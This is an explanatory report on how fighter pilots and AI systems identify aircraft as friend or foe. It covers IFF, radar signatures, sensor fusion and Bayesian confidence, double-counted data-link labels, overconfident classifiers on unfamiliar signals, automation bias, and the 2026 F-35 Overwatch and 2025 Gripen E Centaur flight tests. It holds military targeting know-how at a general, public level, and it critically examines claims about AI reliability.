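# AI threat identification in fighter aircraft: pilot reliance, wrong or falsified information, and culpability

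## How a fighter pilot tells friend from foe

Combat identification is the task of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, accurately enough to act on it. Pilots risk killing an ally or a planeload of civilians if they fire too readily, and risk being killed themselves if they wait too long. Fighter pilots once identified other aircraft by eye. Radar-guided missiles now let them fire beyond visual range, where the other aircraft is only a symbol on a display, so they must decide from a picture that software assembles from radar, radio and data-link evidence. Machine learning has begun to enter that software. In February 2026, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced a flight in which an AI model displayed its own identification to an F-35 pilot.

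### One encounter

The following case is invented but ordinary. Its distances are averages for US pilots in the 1991 Gulf War, from *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a study by the Washington defence think tank CSBA.

A controller aboard an airborne radar aircraft (such as the American E-3, or AWACS) reports a single contact 70 nautical miles away at 20,000 feet, heading towards the pilot. At 42 miles the fighter's own radar picks it up. The fighter sends a coded radio question and gets no answer. The radar echo resembles that from the engines of a type the enemy flies. The pilot asks the controller to identify the contact, and the controller replies "bogey", the code word for a contact that nobody has identified. At about 20 miles, the symbol on the pilot's display changes from unknown to hostile, although the controller has reported nothing new.

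Two aircraft flying toward each other at 500 knots each close at nearly 17 miles a minute. In 1991 US pilots fired at an average range of 10 miles. At that closing speed, first radar contact comes just under two minutes before the shot, and the symbol changes about 35 seconds before it.

The pilot can fire, wait or turn away. Firing can't be undone. Waiting may take the pilot into the other aircraft's engagement zone, the region in which a missile fired now could reach its target. Turning away gives the pilot more time but leaves whatever the patrol was protecting more exposed.

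### What the evidence can prove

Identification friend or foe (IFF) uses a coded radio question and reply. An interrogator on the fighter sends pulses towards the other aircraft, whose transponder sends pulses back. *Who Goes There* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes Mode 4, the encrypted form then in use, in which the question carries up to 32 coded pulses and the transponder does not reply if the code is invalid. NATO members have been moving to its successor, Mode 5, since about 2016. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, unless an enemy has found a way to copy it.

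A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an aircraft's identity than a reply. The transponder may be broken or hold the wrong code, and a civilian aircraft has no military mode to answer with. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did this over Vietnam when they entered enemy airspace, because they feared a reply would give them away.

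How strongly a missing IFF reply suggests an enemy depends on who else is flying, as CSBA shows with figures from the 1991 air campaign. On the first day, the coalition flew more than 1,300 combat missions into Iraqi airspace, against just over a hundred Iraqi fighter sorties. If IFF works throughout a mission 95 percent of the time, CSBA expects about 75 coalition failures that day (five percent of 1,300 is nearer 65, but the difference hardly matters here), so a silent contact was about as likely to be a friend as an enemy. On day four, the coalition flew almost 800 sorties and Iraq flew 25. That makes about 40 silent friends to 25 Iraqis, so a pilot who fired on silence alone would have been shooting at a friend six times in ten. The calculation is crude because the 95 percent is an assumption and the method treats every aircraft as equally likely to cross the pilot's path. Even so, a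 missing reply is weaker evidence of an enemy when a larger share of the aircraft are friendly.

Radar can also help identify an aircraft by its engines, without relying on a reply from it. The spinning blades inside a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the waves they reflect, in a pattern characteristic of the engine, and the radar can compare that pattern with a stored library. *Who Goes There* points out that this method identifies engines, and different aircraft share engines. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same one, while F-16s use either of two types. The radar also needs a view of the blades, which it loses when the target turns.

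High-resolution radar can identify an aircraft by the shape of its airframe. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond, in which the wave travels 300 metres, so a whole aircraft shows up as one blob. Pulses of a few nanoseconds can separate individual surfaces. Since an aircraft looks quite different from the side and from the front, the reference library has to hold every potentially hostile type from every angle.

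An emitter is any device that sends out radio energy, such as a radar, and its frequency, pulse shape and repetition rate can reveal its model. The pilot must then infer whose aircraft is carrying it, which is unreliable when both sides buy from the same makers, as they did in the Gulf War. An aircraft that transmits nothing provides no such evidence.

An aircraft's behaviour also helps to identify it. If a controller has watched a fighter take off from an enemy airfield, few would dispute that it is an enemy. Forces also set safe-passage routes for their own aircraft. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), the US services' shared list of radio code words, uses "rider" for an unidentified contact that keeps to the route and "gopher" for one that strays from it. Both contacts remain unidentified, because a friendly aircraft with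 battle damage may take a shortcut and an enemy can learn the route by watching the traffic.

The controller's voice mattered most in 1991. In 27 of 33 engagements with Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft, the AWACS crew supplied the target and its identity before the fighters had detected anything. A controller sees further than a pilot and has more people to help. But the pilot must match what the controller says to the right contact, which gets hard once friendly and other aircraft are within five miles of each other, a situation with the code word "furball". The voice may also be an impostor's, and the code word for that is "gingerbread".

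Visual identification is still the check that everyone understands, but it comes too late for a long-range shot. It can also be wrong. *Who Goes There* quotes an aviation journal's remark that the Soviet Su-27 resembled the American F-14 when seen head-on or from behind.

### From track to label

No single measurement is enough to identify an enemy, as the US services had agreed by 1993, so the aircraft combines several. Its computer keeps a track for each object, which is a running estimate of the object's position, speed and identity. Sensor fusion merges evidence from several sensors, and from other aircraft, into one set of tracks. The display gives each track a category, called an identity label, usually shown as a shape or colour.

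Labels also reach the aircraft over data links such as Link 16, a radio network that aircraft, ships and ground units share. When one participant labels a track, that label appears on everybody's display. In the case of the pilot at 20 miles, somebody else on the network probably relabelled the track. That person may have had better or weaker evidence than the pilot, who can't tell which from the label alone. A matching label on a second display may not be independent confirmation, because both labels may come from the same person's judgement.

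When units disagree about a track, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024) has them settle it by voice on a radio channel kept for supervising tracks. It also covers cases where a fighter's data-link picture is inaccurate. If there is doubt whether the pilot and the controller are referring to the same object, the pilot may ask for a declaration before firing.

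Tracks can also lose their history. An E-3 crew may follow an aircraft from its runway, lose it behind a mountain and pick up an echo on the far side that doesn't show where the aircraft came from. Two aircraft that fly close together can also merge into one return. The best evidence on file is the observed take-off, but nobody can then tell which of the two aircraft it belongs to.

### Rules, statistics and learned models

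Three kinds of software produce labels, and people tend to call all of them AI.

The oldest kind of machine identification applies fixed rules and threat libraries. For example, an engineer might write a rule that displays "hostile" if an aircraft gives no valid IFF reply, its engine pattern matches a particular library entry, and its track began at a particular airfield. The F-15 introduced automatic matching of radar returns against stored aircraft features decades ago. Anyone with access to such a rule can read it and see why it fired. The method fails when the library has no entry for the aircraft, or when an ally flies the same type as the enemy.

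Statistical fusion replaces yes-or-no conditions with weights based on how often friends and enemies produce each observation. The software uses these weights to compute a probability and shows a label once the probability passes a threshold. The calculation about silent aircraft in 1991 is a small example done by hand. The probability will be wrong if the assumed frequencies are wrong or if the software counts the same piece of evidence twice under two names.

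Engineers train a learned model on examples whose identities they know, and the training procedure sets the model's weights. The model may pick up patterns that no engineer would have written down, and for the same reason nobody can simply read off its rule. Rafael Ichaso, a former EF-18 pilot, warns in the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that incomplete or insidious training data can lead such a system into dangerous decisions. He is writing mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and which suits manoeuvring better than identification. But identification models also depend on their training data, and before a war there are few examples of how an enemy will fly and transmit during it.

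Real aircraft mix all three, and how a label is calculated in a current fighter is a matter for the F-35 test.

### Who may call a contact hostile

A label is a claim about a contact's identity, but permission to fire comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may attack. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described combat identification as a set of tools controlled by the field commander, who sets the rules to fit the situation. Who may declare a contact hostile therefore depends on the rules in force.

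In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition pilots could engage an aircraft without further identification if an E-3 crew declared it hostile. Otherwise, the rules required two independent sources of identification. Only the F-15C could supply both by itself, because it had an IFF interrogator and a radar that could recognise aircraft types. Coalition pilots shot down 33 Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft and none of their own, which CSBA finds striking given how crowded the sky was. This shows that the arrangement can work, but it is limited evidence of how often it would, because the war was short and the Iraqi air force soon stopped contesting it.

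Spoken code words distinguish identifying an enemy from having permission to fire on it. In ALSSA's list, "bandit" means a positively identified enemy but gives no authority to engage, while "hostile" means an enemy on whom the rules authorise fire. The list includes a warning that "hostile" on the radio does not mean the same as "hostile" in data-link identification. So when the symbol on the display changes to "hostile" at 20 miles, that change does not clear the pilot to shoot, although the same word over the radio would. With 35 seconds left, the pilot could confuse the two.

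According to a 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article on an F-14 encounter near Libya, rules of engagement seldom if ever set an absolute line past which a pilot may shoot. The article adds that the lead pilot took more precautions than the rules required, partly because he had enough distance to do so.

### False alarms, misses and trust

A false alarm is a friendly or neutral object labelled hostile, such as an allied aircraft flying home with a dead transponder. A miss is a hostile object not labelled hostile, such as an enemy fighter that follows the returning traffic down the safe corridor and stays "unknown" on every display. With the same sensors, requiring stronger evidence before labelling an object hostile reduces false alarms but increases misses. The Patriot missile batteries of 1991 were an extreme case of this caution, because commanders kept them on permanent hold against aircraft.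 According to *Who Goes There*, they shot down no friendly aircraft, although many strayed into defended areas, and they played essentially no part in air defence.

Reliance means acting on the system's output, whether or not the pilot claims to trust it. A pilot who says the hostile symbol looks wrong but fires anyway, because there is no time to check, has still relied on the system.

Automation bias means following an automated output in place of, or against, other available evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong output. For example, a pilot fires on an aircraft labelled "hostile" even though it is climbing slowly along an airline route and answering civilian radar. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because no alert came, as when a pilot ignores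 an aircraft closing fast from the side because it is still labelled "unknown". The outcome alone does not reveal the bias, since a pilot who disregards contrary evidence has made the same mistake even if the target turns out to be an enemy.

A pilot with calibrated trust relies on the system more in situations where it is more reliable. For example, if the label is based on the radar pattern from the target's engine blades, the pilot readily accepts it while the target is approaching head-on and the radar can detect the blades. Once the target has turned side-on, the pilot asks the controller for a second source. To do this, the pilot must know what the label is based on, which many displays don't show.

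### The hope and the fear

The hope is that AI will prevent misidentification. A program can compare every sensor with every library entry many times a second, and it does not tire or fixate on one contact. Ichaso can easily imagine AI giving pilots more accurate and timely information and helping them diagnose threats. He also explains why the best-known demonstration is poor evidence for this. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an AI beat a human pilot in every simulated engagement, but it received its opponent's flight data directly, so it had no sensor readings to interpret. There was also only one opponent, which was known to be hostile.

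The fear is that pilots will accept an AI's misidentifications. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents, because people may favour a system's output even when they see contradictory evidence. Their cases cover Tesla drivers, airline pilots and the crews of ground and ship missile systems. Some of the systems used no machine learning, and none of the cases involves a fighter pilot choosing a target. In the case of the Navy's AEGIS ship system, the harm came instead from a bias against the automation.

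Both expectations could be true of the same aircraft, with fewer wrong labels overall and pilots catching fewer of those that remain. Much depends on what other evidence the pilot has. A driver can look up at the road, but when another aircraft is beyond visual range, the system has already used most of what the pilot could check its label against (the missing reply, the engine pattern, the data-link report).

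## The 2026 F-35 test of AI identification

Lockheed Martin calls the test Project Overwatch. Nearly everything public about it comes from the company's short press release of 23 February (Lockheed Martin, 2026). During a flight at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, a machine-learning model that the company had built and trained "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters" and put its own identification on the F-35 pilot's display. According to the company, no tactical AI model had done this in flight before.

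This kind of ambiguity arises when one signal matches more than one entry in the aircraft's library. Suppose the receiver picks up radar pulses whose frequency and repetition rate match two radars, one on an enemy fighter and the other on an aircraft that a neutral country flies. A library lookup returns both. A learned model may be able to tell them apart by subtler patterns in the pulses, though Lockheed hasn't said which features its model uses.

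After the aircraft landed, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model to recognise them "within minutes", and loaded the updated version for the next flight. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) describes how the US Air Force handles unfamiliar signals now. Aircraft and other collectors send recordings to analysts at the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida, who send back updated "mission data files". This can take months for older aircraft and hours for a growing number of newer systems. The wing's hours aren't directly comparable with Lockheed's minutes, because they cover the whole process from recording to new file rather than just the retraining.

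### What Lockheed Martin left out

The release contains no error rates. Lockheed doesn't say how many contacts the model identified, how many it got wrong, how the F-35's existing software identified the same signals, or what the pilot did with the new identification. The company claims the model reduced "pilot decision making latency" but gives no times, and a faster decision can still be wrong. It describes loading the retrained model for the next flight but doesn't report how that model performed.

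No outside evaluation has appeared either. Lockheed paid for Overwatch from its own research budget, as a spokesperson confirmed to Breaking Defense, so no Air Force contract set requirements for the model. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), covers the year to September 2025 in its latest F-35 report, *F-35 Lightning II*, which contains nothing on AI or on how accurately the aircraft identifies contacts. DOT&E's February 2024 assessment of the F-35's overall mission capability is classified, according to the office's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

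Lockheed appears to have published no further Overwatch results since February. Its next announcement about AI in a fighter, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), came in August and describes a test with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The task in that test was to intercept another aircraft, not to identify whose it was.

The Nellis flight showed only that a learned model can run on the F-35's own computers and that its output can reach the pilot's display in flight. That is a real engineering result, since computing power aboard a fighter is scarce. The flight did not establish how accurate the identifications were. Lockheed did not publish the numbers, and even with them, one flight could hardly have settled the question.

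### How the F-35 builds a track

Lockheed says it integrated the model into the F-35's fusion system, which its engineers have described publicly. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest public account of that system.

The process begins with detection. The F-35 carries a radar, receivers that pick up other people's radio signals, an infrared targeting camera, six more infrared cameras that together cover every direction, and a communications suite that includes IFF. Each detects different things. Thomas Frey, Lockheed's chief scientist for fusion, gave the example of 35 aircraft nearby (Aviation Today, 2018). The infrared sensor might detect all 35, but it would supply only their directions, not whose they were. The radio receivers might pick up 22 of them, and six might be inside the radar's field of view.

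The next step is association, in which the software decides whether each new measurement, from the aircraft's own sensors or over a data link, belongs to an existing track or to a new object. A mistake here carries into the later steps. If the software attaches an enemy radar's pulses to the track of a nearby airliner, the later steps will conclude that the airliner carries an enemy radar, even if they work correctly. The opposite mistake gives one aircraft two tracks. Lemons and colleagues call duplicate tracks a design challenge, and developers used the last few software versions of the F-35's main development phase to clear them from the display.

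The software then updates its estimates of the track's position and velocity, along with a measure of their accuracy. It also updates its estimate of the track's identity at three levels, each with a confidence: affiliation (whose side it is on), class and exact type. For radio signals, the identity evidence depends on the mission data file, which describes the emitters that intelligence analysts expect the aircraft to meet.

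At this point the software also checks a rule that the pilot can program, which Lockheed calls the "ROE assistant" (for rules of engagement). The rule specifies which kinds of sensor evidence must be present, and at what confidence, before the system marks the track as ready for declaration. A cautious pilot can require more evidence or higher confidence. But the rule relies on the software's own confidence figure, so if that figure is too high, even a strict rule can let the error through.

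Finally, the results go to the pilot's display and to the systems that control weapons and countermeasures. About once a second, the software checks each track for missing information, such as an exact type or a better position, and tasks a sensor to collect it. The cycle then repeats with the new measurements.

Lockheed hasn't said where the Overwatch model fits in this cycle. It calls the model's output an "independent Combat ID", which probably means the model produces its own identification alongside the existing library's. The pilot might see both and compare them, or the software might merge them into a single confidence figure, in which case the result would depend on how it merges them.

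### Calculating a label

Lemons and colleagues don't explain how the F-35 turns evidence into a level of confidence. NATO's standard method, the Identification Data Combining Process, is public in outline. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, a 2018 paper by Bodenmüller for Airbus on ship and ground command systems, describes the mathematics. Aircraft may use a different method, but any statistical method has to deal with the same quantities.

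For each source, the system has a table of error rates showing how often the source makes each declaration about each kind of object. For example, the table shows how often a radio receiver reports "enemy radar" when the object carries one and when it doesn't. The system also uses the force mix, which is the share of friendly, enemy and neutral objects that commanders expect in the area. It multiplies the likelihoods from the different sources together, then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the product with the force mix and calculate the probability that the object is friendly, enemy or neutral.

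If 5 of 100 contacts are hostile, a classifier that labels 95 percent of hostile contacts and 3 percent of the others "hostile" will on average label 4.75 contacts correctly (5 × 0.95) and 2.85 wrongly (95 × 0.03). Of the 7.6 contacts labelled hostile, 4.75 are hostile, so a contact with that label has a 62.5 percent chance of being hostile. The pilot needs this probability, which depends heavily on how many harmless aircraft are around to be mislabelled. Most people expect it to be nearer 95 percent, but that is the chance that a hostile contact gets the label. With the same classifier, the chance that a labelled contact is hostile is 24 percent if only one contact in 100 is hostile, and 97 percent if half are.

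A second hostile label, from a source with the same error rates whose mistakes are independent of the classifier's, would raise the probability that a contact is hostile from 62.5 percent to 98.1 percent. Before any label, the odds that a contact is hostile are 5 to 95. Each hostile label multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.03, or about 31.7, because the label is that much more common on hostile contacts than on others. One label gives odds of about 1.67 to 1, and two give about 52.8 to 1.

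Whether 98.1 percent is enough to fire depends on how bad each kind of error would be. The NATO process uses a table that assigns a loss to each error, and the system recommends the identity with the lowest expected loss. As a simpler example, suppose that firing on a contact that isn't hostile is 50 times as bad as sparing one that is. If *p* is the probability that the contact is hostile, the expected loss is 50 × (1 − *p*) from firing and *p* from holding fire. Firing has the lower expected loss once *p* passes 50/51, about 98.0 percent. The probability is just above that threshold with two independent labels and far below it with one.

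The mathematics does not determine the 50. If commanders judged the two errors equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent and a single label would pass it. Bodenmüller explains that systems can hold several loss tables and switch between them, for example when the alert state rises from peace to tension, or when an object enters a zone that the force defends around itself. A contact can therefore turn hostile on the display without any new information about what it is. This could also explain why the symbol changed at 20 miles in the invented encounter.

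### Counting the same evidence twice

The increase from 62.5 to 98.1 percent depends on the two labels being independent. Suppose the fighter's classifier labels a contact hostile and the fighter sends that label over the data link. Another aircraft adopts the label and sends it back, and the fighter's software counts it as a second independent label.

| Evidence | Probability the software computes | True probability | Does the software's figure pass 98.0%? |
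|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile label | 62.5% | 62.5% | No |
| Two independent hostile labels | 98.1% | 98.1% | Yes |
| One hostile label, repeated over the data link | 98.1% | 62.5% | Yes |

In the last row, no sensor has failed and nobody has falsified information. Out of 10,000 contacts, 500 of them hostile, the classifier labels 760 as hostile, including 285 that are not. A force that fires whenever the computed figure passes the threshold would fire on all 760. If the labels were independent, it would fire on about 460, including 8 or 9 that are not hostile.

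If the second source copies the classifier on even one contact in a hundred and judges the rest independently, two hostile labels give about a 97.6 percent probability that the contact is hostile, which is below the threshold.

Lockheed's engineers have built in a guard against one form of this problem. Frey told Aviation Today that an F-35 shows its pilot everything it has measured or received from others, but sends out only what its own sensors measured. He calls the second-hand material "rumors". If every aircraft passes on only its own measurements, second-hand information can't circulate through the network and be mistaken for confirmation.

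The rule covers only what F-35s send. They also receive labels over Link 16 from other participants, who may have them second-hand. Because such a label arrives without the evidence behind it, Bodenmüller would prefer systems to exchange the underlying likelihoods. The receiver could then see, for instance, that two "hostile" labels both came from the same radio intercept. NATO evidently took the problem seriously too, since the contents list of *STANAG 4162* (2009) includes a chapter on fusion options for sources that depend on each other. NATO replaced that edition in 2023.

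First-hand measurements aren't always independent either. Two F-35s carrying the same learned model might receive the same unusual signal from an allied aircraft. Each would measure it with its own antennas, so both reports would be first-hand in Frey's sense. But if the model on one aircraft mistakes the signal for an enemy radar, the model on the other probably will too, so their agreement adds very little evidence. The same doubt applies to Overwatch's "independent" identification on a single jet. If the model and the existing library both use pulses recorded by the same receivers, a distorted recording can cause both to misidentify the signal.

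A good system would check for disagreement between sources as well as agreement. In the process Bodenmüller describes, the software compares every pair of sources and alerts the operator when one rates a category as very likely and another rates it as very unlikely. It also alerts the operator when the combined evidence points to an identification that is improbable given the force mix. These checks would catch an IFF reply that contradicts a radar match, but they can't catch a mistake that two sources share, because the sources would agree.

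### Signals the model has not met

All these calculations assume the classifier's error rates are known. For a learned model, those rates come from tests on recorded examples, and they hold only as long as the signals received in flight resemble the recordings.

A small invented model illustrates the danger. It distinguishes radar A, which sends about 1,000 pulses a second, from radar B, which sends about 2,000. Training produces a score that is zero at the midpoint of 1,500 pulses and rises by one for every 100 pulses above that. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability that the signal comes from radar B. An ordinary radar B at 2,000 pulses scores 5, which gives a reasonable probability of 99.3 percent. A previously unrecorded radar sending 3,000 pulses a second scores 15, so the model identifies it as radar B with a probability of 99.99997 percent, higher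 than for an ordinary radar B, even though the signal is less like those in its training.

The arithmetic is working as designed, because the model has only two possible answers and their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. The more a signal differs from radar A, the more the model favours radar B. Larger neural networks use many more measurements and draw more complicated boundaries, but most classifiers end with a similar calculation that divides 100 percent among the categories they were trained on. A high figure for B therefore means that the signal is much more like B than like A, but a pilot will naturally read it as "almost certainly B".

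Engineers can add a check that measures how far a signal lies from all the training examples and labels it "unknown" if the distance exceeds a limit. That limit is hard to set because, as Breaking Defense explains, a novel transmission may come from a new threat or from a well-known radar that has switched modes. A tight limit makes the system label familiar radars "unknown" every time they change mode, but loosening it lets the system mistake new radars for known ones.

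Other methods represent ignorance separately from probability. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, a 2022 article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, observes that the evidence for identification is often sparse, and argues that an automated system has to convey its ignorance to the user as well as its uncertainty. In such a belief model, the software can assign part of its belief to a group of candidates without dividing it among them. This distinguishes a contact with no evidence from one with good evidence that is evenly split, whereas an ordinary probability might be 50 percent for both. Lockheed hasn't said whether the Overwatch model can answer "unknown".

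The US Air Force had already seen this problem in another kind of target recognition. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the Air Force staff, described an experimental algorithm that looked for missiles on the ground. It had been trained on images of a single missile taken from an oblique angle. When the Air Force tested it on images from another sensor, showing several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was around 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data. The numbers don't carry over to the F-35, because the algorithm identified ground targets from images, with no radio signals and no fighter pilot involved. But the two-radar model has the same kind of failure, and in both cases the confidence figure doesn't reveal it.

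Older fusion software has similar limits. Mitchell and Schuck, both of Lockheed Martin, write that engineers must tune any practical fusion engine to particular sensors and kinds of track. The engine for a fifth-generation fighter (the F-35's generation) may do very well on the air-to-air tracks it was tuned for and do worse, or even fail, on other data. Overwatch should therefore be judged against the existing library on the same unfamiliar signals. One advantage of a library is that it can return no result when it finds no match.

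### Too few enemy examples

The shortage of enemy examples before a war is partly deliberate. Air forces reserve some radar modes for wartime so that nobody can record them beforehand, and an exporter may sell radars with different settings from those on its own aircraft. Friendly signals are available in any quantity, so a training set tends to contain many examples of friendly aircraft and few of enemy aircraft.

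The shortage affects testing as much as training. Suppose engineers test the model on 20 separate recordings of an enemy radar that it never saw in training, and it identifies all 20 correctly. A model with a true hit rate of only 86 percent would do the same about one time in 20, so the test can't rule out such a rate with much confidence. In the example of the 100 contacts, lowering the hit rate from 95 to 86 percent reduces the probability that a contact with two independent hostile labels is hostile from 98.1 to 97.7 percent, just under the threshold for firing. False alarms have a larger effect. If allies arrive with unfamiliar equipment and the model mislabels 6 percent of non-hostile contacts instead of 3, that probability falls to 93 percent, but the software will keep computing 98.1 percent until someone corrects its table.

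An enemy can also exploit these gaps deliberately, by transmitting signals that it has designed to be misread.

Lockheed's answer to the shortage is rapid retraining, which is sensible because the war itself is the best source of data on enemy signals. If a fighter comes home with a recording of a new radar, every aircraft that flies the next morning could recognise it. The retraining takes minutes, but the labelling is harder. A recording contains pulses and the direction they came from, and a person or tool has to work out from other evidence which air force sent them. If the label is wrong, retraining spreads the mistake to every aircraft that loads the update, and they will all agree on the wrong identification.

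Training a neural network to recognise a new radar can also make it misidentify radars it used to get right, because it uses many of the same weights to recognise different radars. Engineers can detect this only by retesting the old categories after each update.

The F-35's ordinary software gives some reason to worry about that step. According to DOT&E, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the performance of one new software version in the year to September 2025, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign that the developers had not tested adequately for such side effects. The developers had planned three iterations of that version but needed at least thirteen, and more than 45 months after its first development flight it had still not reached operational squadrons. None of this involved a learned model, and replacing one model file is a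 much smaller job than revising the whole aircraft's software. But Lockheed's proposal would have engineers make a change between two flights, and slower changes to the F-35's software have repeatedly broken functions that worked.

Errors in service would also be hard to count. DOT&E found that unstable software sometimes forces F-35 pilots to reset their mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system can't log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them. A wrong identity label is much harder to notice than a reset. The fleet could fly with the model for years without producing the error rates missing from the press release, unless the aircraft records what the model displayed and somebody later establishes what the contact was.

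## The 2025 Gripen E flights and the prediction of enemy movements

Overwatch showed the pilot an identification but did not fly the aircraft. In an earlier test in Sweden, in May and June 2025, an AI agent called Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E fighter and cued its pilot when to fire. The opponent's identity was never in doubt. A firing cue depends on where the other aircraft will be when the missile arrives, which no sensor can measure.

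### Three flights over the Baltic

Helsing, a German defence company, built Centaur, and Sweden's Defence Materiel Administration paid for the tests. Saab (2025) reports three flights, the first on 28 May and the third on 3 June. According to Helsing (2025), the Gripen's pilot switched on Centaur, which then had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres, using the Gripen's own sensors. The pilot could take back control at any time. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Centaur cued the pilot to fire and that the missiles were simulated.

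On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angle at which the aircraft met, and switched off the command-and-control data in some runs. TWZ reports that an airborne early-warning aircraft was sending targeting data to both fighters, so when the data was off, Centaur presumably had only what the Gripen E itself could detect.

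Accounts differ on whether the first two flights took place in a simulator. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that they did. But Jennings, in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, quotes Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, as saying that a Gripen E took off with the agent aboard on 28 May, and Helsing lists that date among its live flights. Perhaps the real aircraft flew against simulated opponents on those two flights.

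Neither company's announcement included results, such as how many engagements Centaur fought, how many it won, or whether the pilot ever disagreed with a cue. Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft in complex missions. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with Centaur, said it is "not a given" that a pilot will beat an AI-supported opponent. Both claims may be true, but they come from the sellers, and Saab owns 5 percent of Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*.

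Antoine Bordes of Helsing told reporters that the agent on the third flight had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying in a few hours. It did so in simulation, through self-play reinforcement learning, in which copies of an agent learn by fighting one another. The figure measures only how much the agent practised, and the practice was no more realistic than the simulator. An agent that has mostly fought versions of itself may be poorly prepared for a human who fights differently. That is a good reason to fly it against a crewed Gripen, and the scores would have shown how well it coped.

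The flights went further than the AlphaDogfight trials in one respect, because Centaur had to follow its opponent with real sensors. But it didn't have to work out whose side the opponent was on, and neither did the AI agent in the American X-62A, a modified F-16. The X-62A flew 27 intercepts against a crewed jet in tests that Lockheed announced in August 2026, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates AI-Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026).

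Saab has since built its own agents and flown one on a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range scenarios, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company expects operational testing or use within months. Taylor's (2026) *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing* reports that Helsing plans to put Centaur in its CA-1 Europa. That aircraft has no pilot aboard to receive a cue.

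### Where the aircraft will be

Helsing hasn't said how Centaur predicts an opponent's movements, or whether it computes a predicted path. Reinforcement learning rewards good actions, so any prediction about the opponent may be spread through the agent's weights, whereas other software computes a path that engineers can inspect.

The simplest method assumes that a contact will keep its current heading and speed. If it is flying north at 500 knots, the software predicts that it will be 8.3 nautical miles further north in a minute. This works well for airliners but badly for fighters, which turn more often and harder. The table shows the prediction error in two cases. In the first, the measured heading is off by 2 degrees. In the second, the heading is right, but just after the measurement the contact begins a level turn at 45 degrees of bank, which is gentle for a fighter.

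| Seconds ahead | Distance flown | Error from a 2-degree heading mistake | Error if the contact turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 km | 45 m | 120 m |
| 10 | 2.6 km | 90 m | 490 m |
| 20 | 5.1 km | 180 m | 1,900 m |
| 35 | 9.0 km | 310 m | 5,700 m |

The error from a wrong heading grows in proportion to time, so a prediction seven times as far ahead has seven times the error. The error from a turn grows faster because a turn is an acceleration. At 45 degrees of bank, the sideways acceleration equals gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For about the first 20 seconds, the error is close to half the acceleration times the square of the time, which gives 490 metres after 10 seconds (½ × 9.8 × 10²). From 5 to 35 seconds, the error grows nearly fiftyfold.

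The pilot in the invented encounter had 35 seconds. In that time the contact could turn left or right, so its possible positions would span more than 10 kilometres from side to side, even if it never banked more steeply than this.

A better tracker runs several models of motion side by side, for example for straight flight, a left turn and a right turn. Each model predicts the next radar measurement, and the software shifts probability towards whichever predicted it best. Suppose the software starts with 80 percent on straight flight and 10 percent on each turn, and the radar's positions are typically off by 100 metres. The contact begins the 45-degree turn to the left. After 5 seconds it is only 120 metres from the straight path, which could easily be radar error, so a measurement there raises the probability of a left turn only to about 20 percent. After 10 seconds it is 490 metres away,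 and the probability is above 99.9 percent. The method can detect a turn soon after it begins but can't predict it beforehand.

To predict a turn, the software needs to estimate what the other pilot is trying to do, which engineers call intent recognition. They train a model on sequences of speed, height, heading and radar use from flights whose purpose they know, such as attack, patrol or withdrawal. For a new track, the model gives each purpose a probability. The software then predicts a path, giving more weight to manoeuvres associated with the most likely purpose.

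Intent is harder to learn than identity because few recordings of enemy flights come with a reliable account of what the pilot intended. Most examples therefore have to come from simulations and exercises, where the enemy's behaviour reflects one's own side's assumptions. The model also has the same weakness as the classifier that could only choose between two radars. If its only options are attack, patrol and withdrawal, it will assign them probabilities that add up to 100 percent, even when the aircraft is a lost airliner. A straight path towards the fighter is also consistent with both an attack and an airline route that happens to pass that way.

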